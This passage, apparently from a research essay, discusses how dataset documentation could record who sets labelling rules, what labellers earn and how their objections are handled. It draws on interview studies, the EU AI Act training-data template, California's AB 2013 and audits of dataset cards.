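All of this is accurate. A reflexive entry for the same rule might look like this:

| Field | Entry 14: comments that contain a slur |
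|---|---|
| Decision | Labellers mark every comment that contains a listed slur as abusive, whoever wrote it and whatever they meant. |
| Decider | The platform company's manager in charge of the guidelines. |
| Authority | The contract lets the company set the guidelines and reject labels that don't follow them. Nobody else had to approve the rule. |
| Reason | The manager said the rule was for the users' benefit. The sales department had requested it by email a week earlier. We infer that protecting advertisers was also an aim. |
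| Alternatives rejected | Leaving the decision to the labellers, as before. We found no sign that anyone considered a separate label for comments that shouldn't appear next to advertisements. |
| Objections | Several labellers told the outsourcing firm's project manager that members of the insulted group use the word among themselves. We found no reply, and don't know whether the company's manager saw the messages. |
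| Who was absent | Members of the insulted group and the people who wrote the comments. The company didn't ask them, because the launch date left no time. |
| Who may read the entry | Everyone. The company keeps the email, and a person outside both firms keeps the labellers' messages. |
| Date | In force from 12 March 2026. We wrote this entry on 16 March. For the effect on the labels, see entry 17. |

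With the datasheet line, a later user can apply the same rule to new comments and get matching labels. If she knows how the group uses the word, she can also work out that the rule will cause trouble. But she can't tell whether the company had a good reason for it, so she has to accept or change it blindly, as Nygard feared.

The entry gives her more information. Suppose she is building software for a forum that carries no advertising. One likely reason for the rule doesn't apply to her, and she knows that nobody asked the group. According to Entry 17, the rule reversed 900 of the 1,200 labels on comments with the reclaimed slur. She could ask three members of the group to relabel those comments, which would take 3,600 judgements, or 2 per cent of the 180,000 in the original dataset. Someone who filters comments for an advertiser might read the same entry and decide to keep the rule.

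She still depends on whoever wrote the entry. The inference about advertisers could be wrong, and she can't read the email. But she can see which parts are inference and who has the evidence, so she knows what to ask for.

### Who fills in the fields

If the company's manager wrote all of entry 14, the email and the objection would probably be missing, because the manager might have forgotten the email and never seen the objection. It would be better for the manager to write the decision, the reason and the alternatives, for the labellers to write their objections in whatever language they prefer, and for someone else to add the other evidence and list the people who were absent. Each writer should be able to comment on the others' text but not rewrite it.

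Labellers need a quick way to add to the record. The workers in Miceli and colleagues' study preferred to enter information through simple checklists or multiple-choice forms, and to read it in a more visual format. One team leader at Alamo pointed out that people share a lot of knowledge in daily conversation, and thought an email, a chat or a spreadsheet could be enough of a record. To record an objection, a labeller might only have to forward the message she had already sent.

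Alamo's workers also suggested using game elements to encourage and measure participation. The firm had recently displayed everyone's performance on a scoreboard, so this could easily become another way to rank people.

Fixed fields can also limit what people contribute. *Power to the People?* (2022) makes this criticism of the Data Card Playbook, a set of group activities for writing data cards. Because the activities are meant to improve the dataset, participants get predefined roles and very clear tasks. The nine fields have the same weakness, so a labeller whose concern fits none of them should be able to add a field. In the role-play, pay was listed only because the labellers could write their own cards.

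In some projects, the decider's field could also name labellers. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes multilingual workshops in which journalists and activists helped label news about gender-related violence. If such a group settled a definition together, the entry could name the whole group. It should still identify the organisers, who presumably had more say over the subject and the schedule.

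A team should write entries while the work is going on. The organisers of World Wide Dishes, a community dataset about food, kept a shared document where they discussed feedback as the project developed. *The Human Labour of Data Work* (2025) reports that nine of them also wrote reflections after data collection ended. Later reflections are worth adding, partly because people may be more willing to criticise a project once it is over, but the team should date them separately.

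### What stays private

Action Data's Syrian labellers wanted the documentation to show how much workers earned and what their work was for, but to keep each person's earnings private. They had reason to be careful, because their tools meant they had to share accounts and log each person's annotation count in a spreadsheet that all of them could see and change. A record can give the rate for a task and the usual time it takes without listing individuals.

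Small teams make anonymity difficult. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, had three labellers per country. The paper gives the pay rates but describes the labellers' backgrounds only by country team, so that readers can't identify individuals. This helps, but each team had two women and one man, so any detail about "the man on the Kenyan team" would still point to one person. Eight of the nine labellers volunteered information about themselves, and the researchers filled in the ninth person's details from their own knowledge. The ninth may not have minded, but someone may leave a form blank on purpose. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who want papers to report more about labellers, also warn against collecting sensitive details that are unnecessary or unsafe.

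Data subjects need protection too. An entry about the slur rule shouldn't quote a real comment, because a reader could search for the text and find out who wrote it. An invented sentence would illustrate the rule just as well.

The client's name is a harder case, because workers at both firms wanted to know who had ordered their work and clients often prefer secrecy. The outsourcing firm could tell its labellers the name before they start and put only "a platform company" in the public version. If the client won't allow even that, the field listing who may read the entry should show the restriction, so that labellers can consider it when deciding whether to accept the job.

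Sometimes a team will have to withhold a whole entry. Nygard numbers files consecutively and never reuses a number, and a dataset team could do the same. If the public record jumps from entry 14 to entry 16, readers know that an entry is missing and can ask who has it.

### How entries change

Workers at both firms wanted a history of each project's changes, with the date, the time and the name of the person who had documented each change. A public version would be safer with job titles instead of names. Published datasets rarely include such histories. Hutiri and colleagues audited the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices and found that very few covered basic maintenance, such as how to remove a person's data, number the versions or withdraw the dataset.

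When someone reverses a decision, Nygard keeps the old entry and marks it as superseded. *Architecture Decision Record* is stricter, and recommends never changing an entry once the team has accepted it. Suppose the invented company drops the rule about slurs in June. The team writes entry 22, links it to entry 14 and notes which version of the dataset each applies to. Anyone who downloaded the data in April still needs entry 14, because their copy has the 900 reversed labels.

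The same guide suggests noting what would make the team reconsider a decision. For the slur rule, this could be the advertiser leaving or a complaint from the insulted group. Without such a note, the rule might outlast its purpose because nobody had a reason to revisit it.

Privacy requires an exception to the ban on editing. If a detail in entry 14 turns out to identify one of the labellers who objected, the team should remove the detail from every copy it controls, including older versions. It should then add a dated note that something was removed, without describing it.

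## Why are power relations so seldom recorded, and what does the law require?

Writing an entry like the one about slurs might take an hour, but companies that order datasets often don't record even simpler things. In a 2021 study, Miceli and colleagues asked data workers, managers and engineers what they documented and why. Only six of the thirty interviews were with people who build computer vision products, at companies in Germany, Spain and the United States. These companies seemed the least inclined of any in the study to document how they worked.

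### "If the customer demands it"

Most people blamed a lack of time. Andre, an engineer at an American start-up that makes scanners to detect contamination on hands, said documentation ranked below many other things the company had to do. His colleagues knew a lot that nobody had written down, and he thought recording it would take far too long while they kept the company running. Emmanuel, who works in Barcelona on machines that sort waste, said documenting didn't count as a task, so his deadlines didn't allow time for it.

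Outsourcing firms document more, but they sell their workers' hours. Nati, at Emérita in Buenos Aires, said a client might buy eighty hours for a project of a week or two, and that spending twenty of them on documentation would be "a waste of time and money". Recording only the few decisions that affect the labels would take much less than twenty hours, but somebody would still have to pay for that time.

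Clients rarely offer to record power relations. Anna, the intern at Action Data in Sofia, was auditing the firm when the researchers asked her what might lead it to document its work more openly. She replied, "If the customer demands it," but she had never heard of a customer doing so.

Clients also treat many details as confidential, especially product plans and any process they think gives them an advantage. Eva, Action Data's founder, found it hard to carry know-how from one project to the next without revealing a client's secrets. If a client won't explain what the labels are for, the outsourcing firm can't record their purpose. Confidentiality does conflict with documentation, but it doesn't justify leaving everything out. The invented platform company might reasonably hide how its software works, but disclosing that one manager defined abuse and several labellers objected would tell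 competitors very little.

Some records exist but are hard to find or read. At Emérita, a project's objectives were in three different documents, and nobody had settled what each team should document. Eva complained that her workers ignored training documents or asked questions the documents already answered. She attributed this to their limited education and English, which is also a reason to write the documents differently.

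Later studies found similar gaps. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, who named documentation as one of their biggest challenges. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets on four hosting sites. Information on how to use the data was the most common, while the processes that generated the data were very poorly documented. These datasets are public, so secrecy probably explains less of the gap than it would for a commercial product.

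### Decisions nobody notices

People don't record decisions they haven't noticed making, so more time and less secrecy wouldn't be enough. Miceli and colleagues argue that instructions from powerful clients come to seem self-evident, so nobody documents them. An engineer at the invented company may know that she is withholding the sales department's email. But if she copied the majority rule from an earlier project, she may not think of it as a choice, and would leave it out of even a frank account of her work.

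Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. They asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer datasheet questions. The practitioners didn't connect the questions with the ethical problems that had inspired them, and often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. They wanted documentation automated wherever possible. Software can log who changed the guidelines and when, but a person would have to record that nobody considered an alternative.

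A direct question, such as "Why did you keep only the majority label?", can make an engineer notice that she could have done something else. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) examined papers in journals that publish descriptions of datasets, and found that authors best documented the points that the submission guidelines explicitly mentioned. It seems more likely that asking helped than that the journals asked only for what authors would have supplied anyway. But someone has to know which question to ask, and an outsider or a labeller may be more likely to know than the engineer.

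### What would a company gain?

Miceli and colleagues offer four reasons a company might keep a reflexive record anyway: it preserves knowledge, makes firms accountable for what they agreed to, prepares the company for an audit, and may satisfy regulators. They didn't test whether these reasons would persuade a company.

Their interviews give the first some support. Soo, a project manager at a large outsourcing firm in Kenya, described a "lessons learned" folder where staff could look up problems from projects five years earlier. Andre's start-up might need such a folder more than he thought, because when his colleagues leave, it will lose whatever they haven't written down. But a company that wants to preserve know-how has much more reason to record how to outline a faint scratch than to record who overruled the labeller.

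Outsourcing firms also readily keep their clients' instructions so that, in a dispute, they can prove they did what the client ordered. The client has the most authority over the labels, so it has the least to gain from a record of how it used that authority. An outsourcing firm that records its client's mistakes may also lose the next contract.

Preparing for an audit can give a company reasons both for and against keeping a reflexive record. If the public criticises a product, the company can use the record to find out what went wrong and fix it, but the record could also be evidence against the company. Suppose a user sues the invented platform for deleting a harmless comment. The entry about slurs would show the court that the sales department had requested the rule and that labellers' objections went unanswered, so the company's lawyers might well prefer that the entry didn't exist.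 A company that had consulted the insulted group would be glad to have a record of that. Voluntary documentation therefore appeals most to companies with little to hide, and judging the industry by the records it chose to publish would give too favourable an impression.

Regulation could overcome several of these objections. If competitors also have to document their datasets, a company wouldn't fall behind by spending time on it. Customers would also gain a reason to demand documentation. Several interviewees told Miceli and colleagues that laws would be an excellent incentive.

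### The European Union's template

The EU's AI Act requires companies that release general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content used to train them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of this summary, which covers every stage of training, including those in which people rate a model's answers.

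The template requires much more detail about websites than about people. A large company has to list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it collected data from, ranked by the amount of content. Data that people labelled for the company come under "Other sources of data", along with sources such as digitised paper documents, and there the company only ticks yes or no and describes the sources in its own words. No question covers who the labellers were, what they earned or who wrote their guidelines.

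This follows from the template's purpose, which is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights under EU law. The notice also mentions data subjects, consumers, researchers and companies that build on the models, but not data workers. To protect trade secrets, the Commission requires specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. Companies don't have to name a private dataset from a third party unless its use is already public, so a dataset bought from an outsourcing firm can go unnamed.

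OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) shows how little a company may write. Its two-sentence entry for other sources states that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the models, and gives the example of "experienced professionals" who helped represent real office work. It doesn't name a vendor or say whether the professionals wrote the criteria for a good answer or applied someone else's.

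The dates suggest that the prospect of enforcement moved companies to publish. The obligation began on 2 August 2025, and a summary is due when a model goes on the market. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four summaries, plus a Microsoft file that resembled one, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but version 1 of its summary is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the EU's AI Office could start enforcing the rule. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

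By 7 August, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin to which two of the three researchers belong, had found 39 summaries. By December, the lab had listed 80 in *GPAI Training Transparency* and judged that another 46 models needed one. The AI Office is investigating whether companies have complied. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

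The lab also grades the summaries. It gave each of the six OpenAI summaries it graded a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and gave Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, an A and an A+. However, Blankvoort and colleagues count optional information as if it were mandatory, so a company can lose marks while doing all that the law requires. A well-completed form can also score highly even if there was little to put in it. Bria AI, which reported using only licensed data, had few questions to answer and did very well. Since the template has no question about labellers' pay or authority, a summary could presumably get top marks without any information about either.

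The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The technical documentation for these systems must describe labelling procedures where relevant, which comes closer to recording whose rules the labellers followed. But companies prepare this documentation for regulators, not the public. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

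### California's training-data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post documentation for generative AI systems released to Californians in 2022 or later. The law, now *Civil Code section 3111*, lists twelve items to document, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the datasets contain personal information, and when the developer collected them.

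For labelled data, the developer must describe "the types of labels used". If the invented company trained a chatbot on its 60,000 comments, it could answer "abusive and not abusive". It would have to disclose whether it had bought or licensed the dataset, but not how much the 120 labellers earned or who decided that a slur was always abusive. The legislature amended the section in 2025, in a bill that AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists as general maintenance of the state's codes, but the amended text contains nothing about labellers.

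The law calls for a "high-level summary" but doesn't define the term or provide a means of enforcement, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. Companies' disclosures have mostly been brief. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in four paragraphs and a closing line. It mentions data from "human trainers and researchers" but gives no other details about them. Another law firm, Goodwin (2026), compared this summary with Anthropic's disclosure and found that neither company identified a specific dataset. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions datasets the company commissioned.

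A separate notice from Anthropic about model training is slightly more informative, because it lists some of the criteria human reviewers use to judge a model's answers, such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Readers can see which values the company wants reviewers to apply, but not who decides what counts as helpful when two reviewers disagree.

Even these short summaries have led to a lawsuit. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California in December 2025, arguing that its datasets were trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also argues that forcing it to describe how it builds its models violates its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a district judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. The court found the trade-secret claim too abstract, according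 to PPC Land, a trade publication.

xAI appealed, and its lawyers argued the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November and that the law remained in force. California's lawyers say the state wants only general descriptions and that xAI hasn't identified a particular secret it would have to reveal. One of the appeal judges asked them where the state's power to demand information would end.

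That question matters for reflexive records because they would require much more than AB 2013 does. The trade-secret argument is stronger for some fields than for others. A detailed list of what makes a legal brief good may have cost a company millions of dollars, and a competitor could copy it. The job title of the person who approved the list is worth little to a competitor. What the company pays its specialists falls in between, because a rival could use the figure to outbid the company for them.

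Neither the EU summary requirement nor AB 2013 would apply to the invented company's product, because software that only marks comments as abusive or not isn't a general-purpose model and doesn't generate content. Most of the computer vision products in the interviews, such as the waste-sorting machines, would fall outside both laws for the same reasons.

### Supply-chain laws and sourcing standards

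Supply-chain laws treat data work as employment. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (2024) requires very large companies to look for and address harm to people in their supply chains, which could include the treatment of labellers at an outsourcing firm. In December 2025, negotiators agreed to restrict it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to delay compliance until July 2029. Germany's own supply-chain law, in force since 2023, covers large companies and concentrates on their direct suppliers. At Action Data, the labellers in Syria worked for a partner of the supplier, so a client checking only its direct supplier could miss them.

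These laws could lead a company to investigate unpaid wages, but a badly drawn category isn't a labour abuse. A labeller with good pay and reasonable hours may still have to mark a harmless comment as abusive.

Voluntary standards deal more directly with the work. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, published guidelines in 2022 for companies that buy what it calls data enrichment, which includes labelling. It recommends paying above the local living wage, running a pilot first, choosing suitable workers, checking the instructions and giving workers a regular way to communicate with the company. A pilot could have revealed the problem with the invented rule about slurs before workers labelled 60,000 comments. But the company could still ignore the pilot's results or the guidelines altogether.

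| | Who labelled the data? | On what terms? | By whose rules? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | Only if the company volunteers it | No question | No question | Enforceable since August 2026, later for older models |
| California's AB 2013 | No question | No question | Types of labels only | In force, with xAI's appeal undecided on 28 November |
| EU due diligence directive | Only as part of checking suppliers | Serious harm to workers | Not covered | Compliance due in 2029 under the December 2025 agreement |
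| Partnership on AI guidelines | Advice on choosing workers | Living wage | Clear instructions and a way to raise questions | Voluntary |

### The case for making it compulsory

In 2021, before any of these disclosures existed, Miceli and colleagues warned that companies might treat compulsory documentation as "merely an administrative exercise towards compliance". They want people to think about what they are doing, which filling in a form doesn't require.

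The EU summaries support much of this warning. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, accuses most companies of trying to "box-tick" their way out of their obligations. No company had listed the specific websites it collected data from, although the template requires this. When asked whether it used public data for its Phi-4 model, Microsoft answered that it follows privacy law. The lab wants strict enforcement and is guessing at companies' motives, but anyone can compare the companies' answers with the template's questions.

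There is still a good case for making disclosure compulsory. The researchers found at most five summaries at first, and 80 less than a year later. Some of the increase came from new models and longer searching, but the large companies published almost nothing until fines became possible. If a form asked who wrote the labelling guidelines, an evasive or blank answer would also be more revealing than an omission is now.

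The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarises a brief supporting California's law, argues more broadly that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that laws can break this monopoly on information. Clients have similar control over what outsourcing firms can learn, and a regulator could make them explain the purpose of a label when Eva couldn't.

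Miceli and colleagues advise lawmakers to consider the relationship between clients and outsourcing firms before deciding who has to document what. If the duty fell only on outsourcing firms, they would have to explain decisions made by clients who tell them very little, and would probably do the extra work at their own expense. It makes more sense to require the client to record who set the categories, and to pay the outsourcing firm and its workers for their part of the record.

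A law can make a company answer factual questions, even if it can't make its engineers reflect. For data labelled by people, the EU template could include questions about who had the final say over the guidelines, what the labellers earned per hour, how they could object, and what happened when they did. Regulators could check most of the answers against contracts, payrolls and messages.

The Commission has said it will review the template based on experience. It may not be able to add all of these questions, though, because the AI Act calls for a summary of the "content used for training". A question about the guidelines could fit, since the person who decided what a label means arguably helped determine that content. An hourly wage is harder to describe as content, so lawmakers might have to require its disclosure through supply-chain law instead.

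## What changes once these relations are on record?

Making companies answer questions about labelling is worthwhile only if the answers change something. A record might help a dataset's makers notice their own choices, give data workers information or a say, or lead later users to choose and use data differently. It might also let outsiders hold someone responsible, or improve pay and conditions. One of these can happen without the others, since a labeller could learn who set her pay and still earn the same. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary datasheets, company wikis and online dataset cards, which contain much less about power than the invented entry on slurs.

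### Do people notice more?

Karen Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, describes a small randomised experiment with datasheets. (The Boyd who developed QUINTA is someone else.) The 23 participants, mostly engineers and students, received a fictional brief from a jewellery chain that wanted software to find faces in its security footage, and later to recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. They also received 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had chosen to be unbalanced. About 71 per cent appeared to show men and 89 per cent white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet.

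They had about 25 minutes to plan how they would use the photographs, and said what they were thinking as they worked. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with neutral questions and ending by asking whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When participants first mentioned an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
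| In answer to the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The datasheet seems to have helped, but the groups were small. If it had made no difference, chance would still have given the datasheet group a lead at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. The one person who never mentioned an issue had a datasheet but hadn't read it. Everyone without a datasheet named an issue by the end, so a direct question may work as well as a document if someone asks it before the plan is finished.

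Some of the effect is unsurprising, because the datasheet recorded that the photographs came from a website with mostly white, male users, and that the people in them might not have consented. But readers also reacted to duller passages. One engineer kept joking about not caring what was in the datasheet, then read that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them, and said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." That passage was only a "no" answer to a standard question, which suggests that it's worth recording what a team didn't do.

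People who noticed a problem didn't agree on what to do about it. One engineer with a datasheet worried that police might mistake a flagged customer's wallet for a gun, while another with the same datasheet was willing to accept more false alarms because missing a thief would cost the shop more. Two participants considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people to make up for the missing faces, though one soon decided this was "probably not a great idea".

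Boyd tested people reading about somebody else's data, and people documenting their own might react differently. The sessions were also held in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were already on many people's minds. And the study used an ordinary datasheet, from which an engineer can notice that dark-skinned faces are missing without wondering who had the authority to choose the photographs.

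One audit offers a little evidence about how writing records affects the people who write them. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources that developers use to make AI systems safer in Hausa, Swahili or French, and published the audit as a dataset. For each language in each resource, they filled in 31 fields and checked the answers against the original papers and files. The checks exposed mistakes in their first draft, such as a dataset listed under Hausa that didn't include the language. But a factual mistake like that is much easier to catch than an assumption the whole team shares.

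### What happened at the two outsourcing firms

Data workers at Action Data gained some information. By September 2020, after Miceli and colleagues had sent the firm their recommendations, it had started a course that taught workers about the technical and ethical sides of machine learning and where their work fitted into the supply chain. The firm had also built a database of all its past projects, but only managers and clients could see it. After the researchers objected, the firm began writing documents for the workers.

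Both firms might have made much the same changes without the researchers. Action Data now had long-term clients and a workforce in the Middle East that mostly didn't speak English, so it needed written instructions anyway. Alamo was already redesigning its documentation when the researchers got back in touch.

At Alamo, documentation benefited clients as well as workers. Pablo, who led a labelling team, said one client constantly read the team's documentation, sometimes added to it, and shared it with its own staff. This kept the instructions up to date, which presumably helped the labellers too, but it also gave the client a manual that Alamo's workers mostly wrote and maintained. Pablo's team had gone "from not documenting at all to documenting everything", and Alamo's main client kept asking for more. That client ordered 90 per cent of the firm's projects, so refusing was presumably hard.

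Miceli and colleagues told Alamo's managers that the burden of producing all this documentation fell on the workers, and recommended sharing the work more fairly. A reflexive record could also drift towards what clients want, as the wiki had. If a firm lets its biggest client edit the entries, they will probably contain few objections.

The burden would be heavier for people paid by the piece, as Action Data's labellers were. If a labeller earns a fixed sum for 40 hours of work and then spends five unpaid hours on the record, her hourly earnings fall by 11 per cent. She might get some of that time back if the record answers questions she would otherwise have to ask. One Syrian worker said that labellers lose most when communication is poor, because they have to keep adapting their work. Nobody measured whether better records saved labellers more time than they took to produce.

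### Records that name the worker

Documentation can also increase a firm's control over its workers. In 2021 Miceli and colleagues warned that holding teams accountable can turn into surveillance, as with the log of individual mistakes at the Buenos Aires firm. The firm recorded its labellers' mistakes better than it recorded its clients' reasons. Noah, a data worker there, said his project had three measures of individual performance and would soon have a fourth.

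A manager can use such a log to find out who needs more training, but the log is based on the assumption that the client's standard is correct. In the invented dataset, the 1,200 comments with the reclaimed slur received 3,600 labels, an average of 30 per labeller. Suppose one labeller keeps marking all 30 of hers as harmless after the company introduces its rule. The log would show 30 mistakes and lower her accuracy by two percentage points. A reflexive record could show a single objection that she had acted on 30 times. Somebody would have to ask her, though, because she might just have missed the new rule.

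Alamo still measured its workers after giving them more information. At the 2021 workshops, one of its project managers described the wiki as a place where people could see which skills to develop, and mentioned that the firm now had "growth metrics" for each person. A worker might well welcome the chance to learn programming, but her employer still assessed her progress.

Recording objections carries the same danger. If managers can search the entries by name, they can see who complains most. The firm could describe the record as a way to listen to its workers and still use it to decide whom to leave off the next project.

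### Do later users choose differently?

People download documented datasets far more often than undocumented ones. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, where makers can describe their data on a page called a dataset card. In March 2023 only 30.9 per cent of the datasets had a card with any content, but these accounted for 95 per cent of downloads. On average, documented datasets had about 42 times as many downloads as undocumented ones.

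That average is misleading because 82 datasets accounted for 80 per cent of all downloads. If all 82 had cards, the ratio among the remaining datasets would be only about 7 to 1. Even that ratio wouldn't show that cards attract users, because makers may write a better card once a dataset becomes popular, and a well-funded team may produce both better data and better documentation.

Boyd's experiment tests more directly whether documentation affects people's choices. Four of the 11 participants with a datasheet suggested replacing the photographs with a different dataset, and none of the 12 without one did. Chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 4 per cent of the time. But Boyd compared the two groups in many ways, so this difference is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The participants also had no deadline and no manager who had already paid for the data.

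Even a popular dataset's card may lack what a careful user needs. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 had all five recommended sections filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. Yet the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1 per cent of the text on the top 100 cards, while descriptions of the data and their structure made up about 70 per cent. The recommended template has a place to describe the labellers, but no prompt to record who could overrule them.

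Later audits also found large gaps, but they measured different things, so they can't show a trend. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Hugging Face datasets had the most complete documentation on average, and datasets from UCI, an older academic collection, had the least. All 25 Hugging Face datasets had been updated since the start of 2021, and none of the UCI datasets had, so the difference may partly reflect age.

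*Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) surveyed 172 datasets about how people study and reported that 62 (36 per cent) had no data dictionary or similar document explaining what each column means. Someone who can't tell what a column contains is unlikely to ask who decided to collect it.

The newest and largest audit, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026), analysed 97,940 automatically generated inventories of what goes into a model. On average they scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, but only 19.5 per cent for the part that covers the model's written documentation. The software that compiled them may have missed information that a person would have found in ordinary prose. Still, a model's users often depend on its written documentation to find out which datasets went into it.

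For datasets like the invented one, the missing information includes basic facts about how people settled the labels. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, reports that the documentation for about half of them (69) either left out quality checks or was unclear about them. The makers of 24 datasets held meetings about the labelling, but only 10 explicitly mentioned revising their guidelines as a result. The other 14 may have changed nothing, or made changes without reporting them. A user trying to work out why two similar comments have different labels would want to know which happened.

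### A well-documented dataset with poor agreement

A well-documented dataset can still have unreliable labels. XTREMESPEECH, one of the collections in Onuoha and colleagues' audit, has a full data statement. Its makers recruited local fact-checkers as labellers because outsiders might misunderstand what people in each country find hateful. The labellers sorted passages into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech, but for the Kenyan part their agreement was little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.13.

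If the three categories were equally common, people labelling at random would agree on 33 per cent of passages, and a kappa of 0.13 would mean that the fact-checkers agreed on about 42 per cent. Software trained on their labels would learn a distinction that the fact-checkers themselves could barely apply consistently.

Onuoha and colleagues blame the categories, not the labellers. They argue that the makers designed the scale to compare several countries, and that it didn't match distinctions Kenyans make. In their audit, agreement was highest where people from the language community had designed the categories. This is plausible, but in another of their examples, a collection of tweets in African languages called AfriHate, kappa was 0.75 for Hausa and 0.55 for Swahili, even though both used the same three categories. The categories may fit one language better, or the Swahili tweets may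 have been harder to label.

XTREMESPEECH deserves credit for publishing the low figure, because users can then choose to merge the three categories, consult the separate labels or leave out the Kenyan part. Of the 25 combinations of dataset and language in the audit, only six came with a figure for labellers' agreement in that language. If users avoided every dataset with a low score, they would favour makers who hadn't measured agreement over those who had.

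Some dataset makers had a good reason not to measure agreement between labellers. Measuring it requires several people to label the same material, so more people have to read abusive text. A record that gives this reason lets users distinguish concern for the labellers from carelessness, although the labels are just as uncertain in both cases.

Records of where data come from can also stop users from counting the same evidence twice. One Swahili collection of political hate speech has 101,014 labelled items, which its makers merged from three earlier collections. The Swahili part of AfriHate draws on the same three, so a developer who gets good results on both has not tested her model on two independent datasets. Onuoha and colleagues could trace this overlap because the makers had recorded their sources.

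### Can outsiders hold anyone responsible?

When a dataset's makers publish a standard, critics can hold them to it. The makers of UbuntuGuard, a set of safety tests in African languages, decided that machine translations should score at least 70 on their measure of quality. Their Swahili policy documents scored 93.30, but the Hausa ones scored 66.37, and they released the Hausa documents anyway. Because the makers had published both the score and the threshold, Onuoha and colleagues could criticise this without having to argue about what counts as a good translation. The critics don't report whether the makers responded.

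Outsiders also need access to the data, since a record can be wrong or out of date. The online page for NaijaOffens, a dataset of offensive tweets, lists 17,150 labelled examples in a folder that doesn't exist. TukaBench, another set of safety tests, has 986 Hausa prompts according to its paper, but only 300 in the released files. The rest may be released later, but someone who read only the paper would think they were already available.

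Publicizing information can matter more than making it available. People could look up ImageNet's insulting categories for years, but its makers didn't announce their cuts until days after Crawford and Paglen released an app that relied on the open list of categories and made people care about them.

Workers and organisers have often had to expose problems with labour conditions themselves. Miceli gives several examples from the Data Workers' Inquiry. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former content moderator, discovered that former workers at the outsourcing firm Sama, mostly migrant women, were stranded in Nairobi after losing their jobs without pay. The project and a partner organisation raised money, and Ranta helped eleven of them get home. Other participants set up a works council at Telus, a data-work company in Germany, and a group of Kenyan workers formed the Data Labelers Association.

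A works council has legal rights to information and consultation, so it can do more than publish a complaint. But the Inquiry had recruited people who were already involved in organising, and they might have founded the council anyway. The workers learned what was going on from one another, and Miceli doesn't mention a dataset record in any of these cases.

The Inquiry also gave participants protection that someone adding an objection to a dataset record wouldn't normally have. Local legal experts reviewed each piece before publication, and Miceli and colleagues' paper on the method lists union representatives and trauma therapists among the people available to advise participants. Miceli also recalls that funders were wary of a project in which workers could name the companies they accused. An outsourcing firm would probably be even more wary of paying for a record that names its clients.

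### Information without the power to use it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people who can see inside a system may have no power to change it. If those in charge have nothing to fear from exposure, disclosure may achieve little and leave everyone else more cynical. Ananny and Crawford also warned that transparency can harm people. A log of workers' mistakes harms labellers when it exposes them but not the person who wrote a bad rule.

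In their study of the two outsourcing firms, Miceli and colleagues argue that recording details of tasks and wages and letting workers give feedback could make bad working conditions "explicit" and "therefore, contestable". But explicit conditions are contestable only if somebody reads the entry, has somewhere to take a complaint and can complain without losing work, and if somebody else is obliged to answer.

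This gap is clearest in pay, the main concern of Action Data's Syrian labellers, who already knew what was wrong. The managers divided each project's payment equally among the team, however much each person had done, and didn't consult the labellers about the team's size. Adding two workers to a team of six would cut everyone's share by a quarter. The labellers could have learned the team's size from a record before they started, but this would have helped them only if they could afford to turn the job down or bargain for more.

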